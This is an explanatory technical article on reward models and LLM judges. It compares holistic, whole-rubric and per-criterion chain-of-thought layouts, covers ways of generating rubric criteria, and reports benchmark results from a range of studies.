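# Separate chain-of-thought threads for separate criteria in reward models and LLM judges

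## Reward models, LLM judges and ways to lay out a judgement

A reward model is a learned model that scores the answers of another model. Developers mostly use it with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source or whether advice is clear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model in training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy, by having it pick the best of several answers the policy writes to the same request. In both uses, the score replaces a human judgement that would be too slow or too expensive to collect every time.

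An answer can be good in one respect and bad in another, but the training algorithm requires a single number. A model can make one overall judgement. It can also judge each criterion, or stated property of the answer, in a separate chain of thought (reasoning text written before the verdict), with the results combined afterwards.

### Scalar reward models

The classic reward model writes no text. It is a pretrained language model whose output layer for predicting the next word has been replaced with a linear layer that turns the final hidden state into one number. The model computes this score in a single forward pass (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

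The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that an annotator preferred, and the answer $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. Annotators tend to find such comparisons easier than giving each answer a mark, and they do them more reliably. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the pairs to a score $r$ by assuming that

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

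Two answers with equal scores each win with probability 0.5. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Training looks for the parameters $\phi$ under which the recorded preferences are most likely. Multiplying the probabilities of all the pairs, taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and averaging over the dataset $D$ gives the loss, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) writes as

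$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This loss is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing, so most of the loss comes from pairs that it gets wrong or barely right. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. A reward of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

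*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among this simple model's limits that it cannot represent ties, that it assumes transitive preferences (which people do not reliably have), and that it reduces every dimension of quality to one number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces another weakness to the labels. A label records which answer won, but not which property decided the result or how much that property mattered. The model must infer this from patterns across many similar pairs, and it may learn to favor a surface feature, such as length, that correlates with winning.

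### Generative reward models and LLM judges

A language model can also score answers through the text it predicts. *GRAM* (2025) describes the simplest version alongside the scalar design. The model reads the prompt and both answers and predicts a label such as "A", and training raises the probability of the correct label. The survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, separates these models, whose score is a token probability, from models that write out a critique. In the narrower sense, "generative reward model" refers to the second kind, which writes its reasoning before giving a score or preference.

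An LLM judge is any language model prompted or trained to evaluate outputs, whether or not its verdicts are used as training rewards. LLM judges and reward models therefore overlap. A model prompted to rank chatbots for a leaderboard is an LLM judge, and it is also a generative reward model if its reasoned verdicts are used as rewards in training.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers a fairly clean test of whether reasoning improves a judge's verdicts, because it trained one set of judges to reason and another to answer directly, using the same data and base models. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for picking the correct answer and −1 otherwise. On RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known winners, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 98.3% in the reasoning category, against 90.9% for its direct counterpart. It did worse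 on the harder chat pairs, with 81.1% against 85.1%, and the overall scores were close, at 91.2% and 90.4%. Written reasoning seems to help when there is something to work out, so a design that multiplies the amount of reasoning may not improve every kind of judgement.

### Four layouts for one judgement

Suppose two models each write a summary of a medicine's leaflet for patients. An expert scores both summaries out of 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity.

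| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Summary B | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Summary A is accurate but leaves out much of the leaflet. Summary B covers more and uses easier language, but it contains some factual errors. The three criteria, together with any weights and descriptions of the levels, make up a rubric. A judge could approach the task in four ways.

| Layout | What the model sees in one call | What it writes | Calls per answer |
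|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic judgement | The prompt and the answer, perhaps with guidance on what to look for | One chain of thought and one overall score | 1 |
| Whole-rubric judgement | The prompt, the answer and all K criteria | One chain of thought and K verdicts | 1 |
| Separate threads with aggregation | The prompt, the answer and a single criterion | One chain of thought and one verdict in each call, which a later step combines | K, plus 1 if a model does the combining |
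| Self-consistency over a holistic judgement | The same input as a holistic judgement, every time | n chains of thought and n overall scores, from which a program takes the majority or the mean | n |

Scoring both leaflet summaries takes two calls with either the holistic or the whole-rubric layout, and six with either separate threads or self-consistency using three samples per summary. All four layouts also work on pairs, where the model reads A and B side by side and writes a preference instead of a score.

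Each thread's context excludes the scores on other criteria. The thread that judges the clarity of summary A does not contain the summary's 5 for accuracy, so that 5 cannot raise the clarity score. Such an influence is an example of the halo effect, in which a general impression, or the score on one criterion, affects the scores on the others. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric judging, uses a separate call for each criterion to avoid this effect. With N judge models and M criteria, this takes N × M calls.

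Self-consistency reduces error from a different source. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same summary. Averaging over repeats removes part of that noise, but it does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, a majority vote over 16 samples raised the overall RewardBench score of the 7-billion-parameter judge from 82.2% to 84.8%, and that of the larger judge from 91.2% to 91.9%.

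The field has no settled vocabulary. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, calls a rubric holistic if it yields one overall judgement, analytic if it scores several dimensions independently, and atomic if it breaks quality down into yes-or-no propositions. These terms describe the criteria and don't specify whether one call handles all of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses "holistic" for a call that reads the whole rubric and returns a verdict on each criterion, which the table above lists as a whole-rubric judgement.

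Many systems that their makers call multi-criteria have no threads in the strict sense, because they write about all the criteria in one chain. *Reward Reasoning Model* prompts its judge to consider instruction fidelity, helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail, but the judge does so in one run of text that ends in a single preference. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested judges that list separate reasons in order of importance, again within one output. A phrase like "separate calls" can also be misleading. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) made a separate call for each piece of feedback, but each call included all six criteria and returned all six scores. In these designs, the text on later criteria can depend on the text on earlier ones. Branch-Solve-Merge, a prompting method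 that judges each criterion separately and merges the results, does have threads.

### Measures of reliability

Outcome accuracy is the share of cases in which a judge's final verdict matches the reference label, usually a human preference or a known correct answer. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy. With graded scores, the accuracy possible without reading the answers depends on how the labels are distributed, and it can be high. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a baseline which ignored the replies and predicted a constant level matched 60.0% of the human labels. The best of their three main LLM judges, working one criterion at a time, matched 54.6%.

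Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between two raters and $p_e$ the rate that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the *Autorubric* tests, Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models mark research reports against yes-or-no criteria. The models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.53. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 54% agreement. For ordered scores, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. If the expert gave summary A a 2 for completeness, a judge that gives it a 4 incurs four times the penalty of a judge that gives it a 3.

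It matters whether kappa measures judges' agreement with one another or with people. On HelpSteer2, the judges in the decision-model comparison reached a mean weighted kappa of 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) is right to treat the two as separate outcomes, because clarifying rubrics without using human labels brought its judges closer to each other but not to people.

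Stability across repeated runs is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the same judge gets the same request again. Rao and Callison-Burch sent whole-rubric requests for 106 items a second time to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts changed. These rates provide a noise level for interpreting other differences. On the same items, switching between whole-rubric and per-criterion judging lowered agreement by a further 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 points, so changing the layout altered verdicts more than a rerun did. However, the runs in the two layouts were eight days apart, and a model update in between could account for some of the gap. High stability doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that gives everything a 3 is perfectly stable.

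Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. The usual test is to show the judge answer A before answer B, then B before A, and count how often the same answer wins both times. Running both orders doubles the number of calls. The order of the score options can have a similar effect, so *Autorubric* shuffles them by default.

Three benchmarks recur in this literature, all made of answer pairs with a known winner:

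- RewardBench tests whether a judge can pick the better answer across chat, reasoning and safety prompts, often when the difference is subtle but verifiable.
- RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors of content and resists the pull of style, such as length and formatting.
- JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one on hard problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

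The main figure reported for reward models and LLM judges is outcome accuracy, which counts a verdict as correct whatever the reasons behind it. Wang and colleagues also measure rationale consistency, the share of human experts' reasons that a judge's own reasons recover. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the advertisement that the human expert preferred, but o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four and o3-mini's matched none. Even a perfect score on rationale consistency would not establish faithfulness, which means that the written reasons reflect what caused the verdict. Faithfulness requires a different kind of test.

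### Three questions to keep apart

An experiment that compares separate threads with a prompt asking only for an overall score changes three things at once: the judge is given named criteria, it assesses each one in isolation, and it uses more computation. Any of these could explain a gain.

To test whether naming criteria helps, one can compare a holistic judgement with a whole-rubric judgement, using one call for each. The holistic prompt needs checking, because it may already name the criteria and ask for one score at the end. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), which tested rubrics for essay scoring and other tasks, used a holistic prompt that included several sub-criteria. A judge given that prompt gets much of the benefit of a rubric even before the criteria are split up.

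Testing whether isolation helps requires judging the same criteria, in the same words, once together in one call and once in separate calls. The decision-model comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch comes close to this, using identical criterion texts with three LLM judges and nine sets of human-labelled items. Of the 27 differences in accuracy, only two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and both favoured the whole-rubric call on the same set of learner essays. Isolation therefore can't be assumed to help, though the comparison covers only one prompt design and a group of fast, lower-priced models.

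A fair test of either design against repeated overall judgements must give both sides the same computation, and the number of calls is a poor measure of that. In the same study, the per-criterion layout needed 5,003 requests and the whole-rubric layout 1,021. Yet the per-criterion layout cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and with Gemini, mainly because a judge has to write something about every criterion in either layout. At those prices, a set of threads should be compared with a whole-rubric judge run almost twice, or with as many holistic judgements as the same money buys. If five threads beat a single holistic call by two points, that is little evidence that separating the criteria helped unless someone has also tried spending the same budget on a vote among holistic judgements.

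## Where the criteria come from

A judge that works through a list of criteria can miss any fault the list leaves out, and a pointless criterion still affects the score. The quality of its judgments therefore depends heavily on who writes the list and what that writer has read. The writer may be a person or a language model, and may know only the task or may also have read some answers, a reference answer, or the judge's past mistakes. Chen and colleagues similarly divide rubrics by whether the criteria are based on the task, on how models have behaved, or on outside knowledge such as statutes and professional standards.

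### Lists written by people

The simplest source is a fixed list that developers write once and apply to every request. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses a list of five properties, from instruction fidelity to level of detail. Developers can reuse a fixed list without extra work, and anyone can inspect it, but its criteria have to be general. Accuracy and completeness matter for a patient leaflet, a contract review and a travel plan, but they don't specify which warnings a summary of the leaflet must keep.

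Experts can instead write a separate list for each task. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses tasks from Harvey LAB, a collection of more than 1,200 legal assignments with hand-written rubrics. The rubric for one assignment, a memo on a supplier, has 73 criteria, one of which requires the executive summary to give the total contract value of $43.2 million. A judge can check that without legal training because an expert has already decided what to check for. Such lists are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to have models write them.

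### Lists generated from the task alone

A language model can write criteria before any answer exists. Karkehabadi and colleagues compared such criteria with experts' lists on four held-out tasks. Their system reads the instructions and source documents in several ways. One process proposes criteria freely, another goes through the contracts provision by provision, a third follows each company or person across documents, and a fourth starts from stated facts. A last process adds missing figures and references to the others' criteria. Together, the generated criteria covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, whereas generating more criteria in the existing ways added at most 1.5.

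The pools held 336 to 478 criteria, five to eight times as many as the experts wrote, so the system also has to choose among them. It ranks each criterion by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool. The top 60 criteria covered only 34.9% of the experts' list, while 60 chosen using that list covered 87.6%, as much as the whole pool. The ranking favours repetition because ten versions of one requirement raise each other's rank, while a requirement that appears once ranks low. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because one model both wrote the criteria and matched them to the experts', and no person checked the matches. But the gap appeared on all four tasks, and it suggests that choosing a short list is harder than thinking of the right criteria.

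### One list per request or one per answer

If the judge writes its criteria after reading an answer, it can respond to faults nobody foresaw, such as an invented dose in a leaflet summary. DeepSeek's reward model, which learns to write principles before it judges, works this way. But a judge that scores answers one at a time may then use different criteria for each. If it judges summary A mainly on accuracy and summary B mainly on clarity, part of the difference between their scores comes from the criteria. The judge may also pick criteria that fit a verdict it has already formed.

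*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of prompting Qwen3-Max to score answers one at a time, on three benchmarks with different numbers of answers per request. The model scored each answer directly, wrote criteria after reading the request and that answer, or wrote one list of criteria from the request alone and applied it to every answer.

| How the judge works | RewardBench (2 answers) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
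|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Criteria written for each answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| One list from the request alone | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

The advantage of a shared list over separate lists grows from 0.3 to 1.0 to 1.5 points as the number of answers rises. Inconsistency among the separate lists could explain this, since more answers give the lists more chances to diverge. However, the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and content, and scores on RewardBench have little room to rise. A cleaner test would vary the number of answers within a single benchmark.

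Hu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, CE-RM-4B, to write criteria from the request and score an answer against them. The model first learned by imitating examples from Qwen3-Max. For each request, Qwen3-Max wrote three lists of criteria and used each list to score the preferred answer three times and the rejected answer three times. The researchers kept a request only if every score for the preferred answer was higher than every score for the rejected one under all three lists. For each remaining request, they chose the list whose scores varied least, and discarded the request if even those scores varied too much. This left about 2,200 examples.

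Reinforcement learning on about 5,700 preference pairs followed. For each pair, the model writes four lists, then scores both answers twice under each list. The data record only which answer won, so the reward for a list $c$ is the share of score comparisons that agree with that label:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[s^{w}_{j} > s^{l}_{k}\big].$$

Here $s^{w}_{j}$ is the $j$-th score of the preferred answer under the list, $s^{l}_{k}$ is the $k$-th score of the rejected answer, and $n$ is 2. Suppose the preferred answer gets 7 and 8 and the rejected answer gets 6 and 7.5. The preferred answer scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the list's reward is 0.75. Each evaluation also gets its own reward, calculated the same way. The evaluation that gave the preferred answer an 8 gets 1, since 8 is higher than both of the rejected answer's scores, and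 the one that gave it a 7 gets 0.5.

CE-RM-4B averaged 77.4% over five benchmarks. The best other model that scores answers one at a time, which has twice as many parameters, averaged 73.8%. Larger judges that compare answers in pairs still scored higher on some benchmarks. For example, the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* beat CE-RM-4B by 1.4 to 3.0 points on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Averaging four runs of CE-RM-4B raised its overall average to 80.2%.

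Better criteria seem to explain only a small part of the gain from training. Across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, the model's accuracy rose from 72.8% before training to 76.5% after imitation and 81.1% after reinforcement learning. When Hu and colleagues gave the finished model lists of criteria written by the version trained only by imitation, it still reached 80.0%, so most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from applying the lists better. But scores were more stable when repeated evaluations used the same list (variance 0.18) than when each used a new one (0.44).

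The strongest evidence for shared lists of criteria comes from using CE-RM-4B as a training reward. Training against it raised a policy's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 66.5 to 77.6. A policy trained against a similar reward model that wrote its criteria for each answer reached 72.1. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to one request and rewards each relative to the others, so inconsistent lists directly affect the reward. CE-RM-4B goes through all the criteria in one evaluation rather than in separate threads, giving each a sub-score and then an overall score to the answer.

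### Sample answers and the splitting loop

A model can also read several sample answers and write one list of criteria that applies to all of them. This keeps the criteria consistent and lets the model see how answers to the request tend to differ. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, start from such a list and refine it in a loop they call Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD).

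The loop rests on the idea that a criterion which most answers meet is too coarse to tell them apart. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the request and eight sample answers and proposes yes/no criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Explains the side effects" might become "says which side effects mean the patient should stop taking the medicine" and "says how common each side effect is".
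3. A first filter discards any criterion that favours the answers of a weak model, Llama3-8B, over those of a stronger one, GPT-4o.
4. A second filter discards any criterion that largely repeats one already on the list.
5. The cycle continues until the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, the lists grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20. The first filter relies on the rough assumption that the stronger model's answers are better on every criterion worth keeping. If the weaker model writes more concisely, the filter could reject a sound criterion about length.

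Shen and colleagues compared judges with different lists of criteria on JudgeBench and PPE, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. In the last row below, every criterion has equal weight. Giving correlated criteria less weight added another 2.5 to 3.7 points.

| Criteria the judge uses | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
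| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split and filtered by RRD | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |

Lists of criteria written from the request alone made both judges much worse. Lists written after reading sample answers recovered most of the loss, but only GPT-4o on JudgeBench did better with them than with no criteria. The full loop beat the judge without criteria in all four columns.

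This seems to contradict the CE-RM result, where a list written from the request alone was the best of the three options, but several differences between the experiments could explain it. CE-RM's judge scores from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, and its prompt lets it adjust the score for something the list missed. The judges in the RRD study add up yes/no verdicts and prefer an answer only if its total is higher. Short lists of coarse criteria can easily produce ties, which may be why accuracy fell below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Qwen3-Max may also write better criteria than the older models did. A list written from the request alone seems safest when the judge can depart from it.

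The loop takes a lot of computation. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which reproduced RRD as a baseline on 1,147 examples, counted 13,981 calls to split criteria and 273,232 judgements of sample answers. That is about 12 calls and 238 judgements per example before the judge scores any real answers. This much computation is easier to justify for a benchmark that people will reuse than for a stream of new training prompts.

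Splitting can also change what a criterion means. To prevent this, the prompts in *From Structure to Validity* (2026) require the parts to cover the original criterion together and each part to be a necessary aspect of it. A second prompt then checks whether each part can be verified, can separate better answers from worse ones, and contains exactly one requirement that an answer could fail independently. "Gives the correct dose and warns against alcohol" would fail this last check because a summary could do one without the other.

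### Graded scales and yes/no checks

Splitting naturally leads to yes/no criteria, because a narrow enough requirement leaves little to grade. Yes/no questions work badly for broad qualities. In the leaflet example, the expert scored the summaries 2 and 4 out of 5 for completeness, but both would fail the question "Is it complete?" Ten well-chosen questions about what each summary includes would recover the difference. A graded scale needs fewer criteria, but the judge must decide where each level begins. More levels don't necessarily help. In early tests, Hu and colleagues found that steps of 0.1 often produced scores with little support in the evidence, so they settled on half points.

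*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared yes/no criteria with a single score from 1 to 10 on 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-5.2 read each conversation and three answers from strong models, then wrote criteria for it, 12,920 in total. It used the RRD prompt for a first list but not the splitting loop. Three LLM judges then ranked 16 models. The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to 7 models when using the single score and to 14 when using yes/no criteria. After the researchers filtered the criteria, all three judges produced the same ranking.

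The filters removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed, criteria that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and criteria whose verdicts changed between identical runs. They deleted 34.9% of the criteria, and the average gap between neighbouring models rose by 47%. Most of that increase follows from how scores are calculated. A model's score is the percentage of criteria it passes, so removing a third of the criteria would widen every gap by about half if all models did equally well on the removed ones. Filtering can also remove useful criteria. If all 16 models pass a criterion against dangerous advice, it doesn't separate them, but a later model might fail it.

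The agreement on ranks is a real but limited advantage for yes/no criteria. The holistic rankings already had an average correlation of 0.986, so the judges mainly disagreed about models that were close together. The filters used the same judges' verdicts on the same models, which makes agreement after filtering easier to reach. Two of the ranked models had written sample answers used to develop the criteria, which might favour them. Agreement among the judges also doesn't show that they agree with people. Each judge read all the criteria for a conversation in one call, so the gain did not come from judging each criterion separately.

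### Criteria mined from the judge's own errors

In *SESSE*, Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) start from a judge's past errors, whereas all the methods so far try to anticipate what will matter. They ran a holistic judge on 1,985 labelled answer pairs from RewardBench and collected the pairs where it disagreed with the label. The judge then turned these errors into conditional questions, each of which states when it applies, names a property, and asks which answer has more of it.

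A program sorts the questions into 25 groups by meaning and orders each group so that varied questions come first. A model writes a general condition for each group and merges groups that are nearly identical. To judge a new pair, the model first decides which groups apply. It then answers each question in those groups separately with "A", "B" or "not applicable", and whichever of A and B gets more votes wins. This keeps the criteria separate, but limiting each vote to three options leaves no room for a written chain of thought.

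On 1,000 held-out pairs, SESSE did no better than a holistic judge with a chain of thought. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93.3% with SESSE and 94.5% without it, excluding pairs with tied votes, a difference that could be chance. The weaker judges' scores dropped more with SESSE, from 88.0% to 82.0% for Gemini Flash Lite and from 69.8% to 66.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Qwen2-VL-7B's votes also tied on 21.3% of pairs. When Lee and colleagues gave it questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, its best score was still 66.3%, so its ability to answer the questions seems to have limited its score.

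The totals hide large gains and losses on particular kinds of request. On prompts that a model should refuse, explicit questions about refusal raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, its accuracy dropped by more than a quarter because it applied safety questions where they didn't belong. Mining errors can evidently produce questions about things a judge overlooks, but those questions need reliable conditions for when they apply. Mistakes in the labels also carry over into the questions, since a wrong label makes a correct judgement look like an error. With ten questions per group, SESSE needs about 282 calls per pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nothing from more than two per group, and using only two avoids most of those calls.

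### Criteria taken from a reference answer

Where experts have already written a model answer, the criteria can come from that. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, do this with a method called DeCE, which they tested on 224 legal questions. The reference answers separate required information from helpful supporting authorities. A language model turns the required part into criteria, for instance that an answer must mention the affidavit which has to accompany a summons. The judge checks how many of these criteria the answer meets, which gives recall, $R$. It also breaks the answer itself into claims and checks each against the reference, which gives precision, $P$:

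$$R = \frac{\text{criteria the answer meets}}{\text{all criteria from the reference}}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{claims the reference supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}.$$

In one of their examples, an answer meets 3 of 4 criteria, so recall is 0.75, and the reference supports 4 of the answer's 6 claims, so precision is 0.67. The formula $F_2 = 5PR/(4P+R)$ combines the two, giving recall more weight, and comes to 0.73 here.

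DeCE's combined score had a correlation of 0.78 with legal experts' scores, compared with 0.35 for a single score from 0 to 4 by the same judge model and 0.48 for the best of the other methods. The comparison somewhat favours DeCE because the experts' scores had the same structure as its own, based on whether answers met the criteria and whether their claims were accurate. The comparison also covers only 100 answers, each marked by one expert.

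The criteria needed little correction. Experts reviewed all 979, changed 11.95%, discarded 0.7% and added 2.0%. Some edits allowed for other valid precedents, which points to the main weakness of drawing criteria from reference answers, which seldom contain every acceptable answer. A judge that follows a reference answer closely will mark down a correct claim that its writer didn't think of. Yu and colleagues found weaker agreement with experts on precision (0.69) than on recall (0.80), and give citations missing from the reference as a reason to weight recall more heavily.

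Researchers sometimes disagree about where a method's criteria come from. CheckEval (2025) has a judge answer a checklist of questions about each text. Yu and colleagues place CheckEval among methods that need manual rubrics, taxonomies or seed questions, while Lee and colleagues group it with DeCE as a method that derives its criteria from reference answers. The difference matters when choosing a method, because a person would have to write questions under the first description and reference answers under the second.

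### Which text to split into claims

DeCE splits both the answer and the reference. Many judges split only the answer, following a common approach to fact-checking in which a model lists an answer's claims and verifies them one by one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether this helps when a judge must label an answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference. The study compares four designs:

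- The candidate-side judge lists the claims in the answer and checks each against the reference.
- The holistic judge follows a rubric that names correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style, with an instruction not to split the answer into claims.
- The reference-side judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the answer covers each.
- The bidirectional judge makes both lists.

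Each design uses a single call. The experiment therefore tests which text to decompose, and says nothing about whether judging criteria in isolation helps.

Each of the three datasets has 400 rows, two for each of 200 questions. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answer covers several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. On ASQA, the choice of text made a large difference to accuracy:

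| Judge on ASQA | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85.00 | 97.50 | 90.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 72.00 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00 | 69.75 | 86.75 | 75.50 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50 | 81.00 | not run | not run |

Splitting the answer into claims scored 7.25 to 15.5 points below the holistic rubric, while splitting the reference scored 12.5 to 21.3 points above it and used 28 to 29% more tokens. The likely cause is that a list of an answer's claims can't show what the answer omits. For example, one ASQA answer gives only the Thirteenth Amendment's ratification date, while the reference also covers its passage. The ratification claim is correct, but the list of the answer's claims doesn't include passage. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of incomplete answers when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference.

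On QAMPARI, the candidate-side and holistic judges ranked in the same order, with a smaller gap of 1.75 to 7.0 points. The holistic judge was already above 99%, so the reference-side design could improve on it very little, though it used 63 to 69% more tokens. On TruthfulQA, the wrong answers contradict the reference rather than omit part of it. Candidate-side splitting matched or beat the holistic rubric there for all four judges, with a statistically significant advantage for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. Checking claims one at a time seems to help a judge notice a contradiction.

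The ASQA gap could also come from wording, since the holistic prompt mentions completeness and the main candidate-side prompt doesn't. Zhang tested a candidate-side prompt that asks for completeness on 50 rows. Opus 4.6 stayed at 78%, while the holistic versions scored 88 to 94%. Allowing longer outputs didn't close the gap either. The bidirectional judge writes the same list of missing claims as the reference-side judge, yet it was less accurate on ASQA for every model that ran both. Adding the second list apparently interfered with the verdict, though the experiment can't show how.

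The size of the reference-side advantage depends heavily on how Zhang made the labels. The supported answers are exact copies of the reference, and the partially supported ones on ASQA and QAMPARI contain half of the benchmark's list of answers. A judge that lists the reference's claims and looks for gaps is therefore doing almost exactly the check that determined the labels. To test a looser standard, Zhang labelled 60 rows by hand. These labels differed from the constructed ones on nine rows, all correct but incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang counted as supported.

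Those nine rows reversed the order. The reference-side judge came first and the candidate-side judge last under the constructed labels for all three models that ran both designs, but under the hand labels the candidate-side judge came first, with 54 or 55 of 60 correct, and the reference-side judge last, with 50 to 52. The candidate-side judge beat the holistic judge by only one or two rows, and one person supplied the hand labels, so the check can't establish which design people would generally prefer. It does show that before choosing what the judge should list, a developer has to decide whether an incomplete but correct answer should pass.

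Another test used model-written answers. The reference-side judge accepted only 16 to 38% of the full answers as supported. The judge may have been too strict, or the answers may have left out parts of the reference, since nobody had checked that they were complete.

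## Judging each criterion in its own chain of thought

A judge can apply all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. If separate calls improve the verdicts, either the text about other criteria made the single-call verdicts worse, or the judge reasoned more about each criterion when it had separate calls.

### What a thread can and cannot see

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token depends on the text before it. Call the request $x$, the answer $y$, the criteria $c_1,\dots,c_K$, and the reasoning and verdict on criterion $k$ together $t_k$. In a whole-rubric call, the model writes

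$$t_k \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x,\, y,\, c_1,\dots,c_K,\, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}),$$

so the text on the third criterion depends on what the model wrote about the first two. A thread works from much less:

$$t_k \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x,\, y,\, c_k).$$

No verdict can carry over into the next one, and the order of the criteria makes no difference.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of such carry-over. The benchmark consists of paired answers to questions about images, with a human preference for each criterion. One question asks for a man's age, as a single ten-year bracket, and a description of his hair. Response 1 says he is in his 30s but adds remarks about period clothing that the picture doesn't support. Response 2 keeps to what is visible but says "late 30s to early 40s", which isn't a single bracket. The annotators preferred Response 1 for completeness and Response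 2 for factuality.

OpenAI's o4-mini reached both of these verdicts in separate calls. In a joint call, it was instructed not to let one judgement influence another, but it criticised the age range under completeness and then used the same complaint against Response 2 under factuality, so Response 1 won on both criteria. The invented clothing, which had decided the factuality verdict in the separate call, now counted in Response 1's favour under completeness.

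Isolation doesn't stop every kind of halo. Each thread still reads the whole answer, so fluent writing can raise the accuracy score even when the thread contains no clarity score. The threads also run on the same model and share its blind spots. Human raters show halo too. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), one of two human raters showed at least as much halo as any of the twelve LLM essay judges using the same instrument.

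### What separate threads lose

Seeing the other criteria can help a judge score each one. Suppose summary B of the medicine leaflet gives the wrong dose. A judge that sees the whole rubric can tell that accuracy covers this error and leave it out of the clarity score. A thread that has only a one-line definition of clarity may lower the clarity score because the dose is wrong, and the completeness thread may lower its score because the correct dose is missing. The same error then lowers three scores. Definitions that state what each criterion excludes can help, but someone has to foresee the overlaps.

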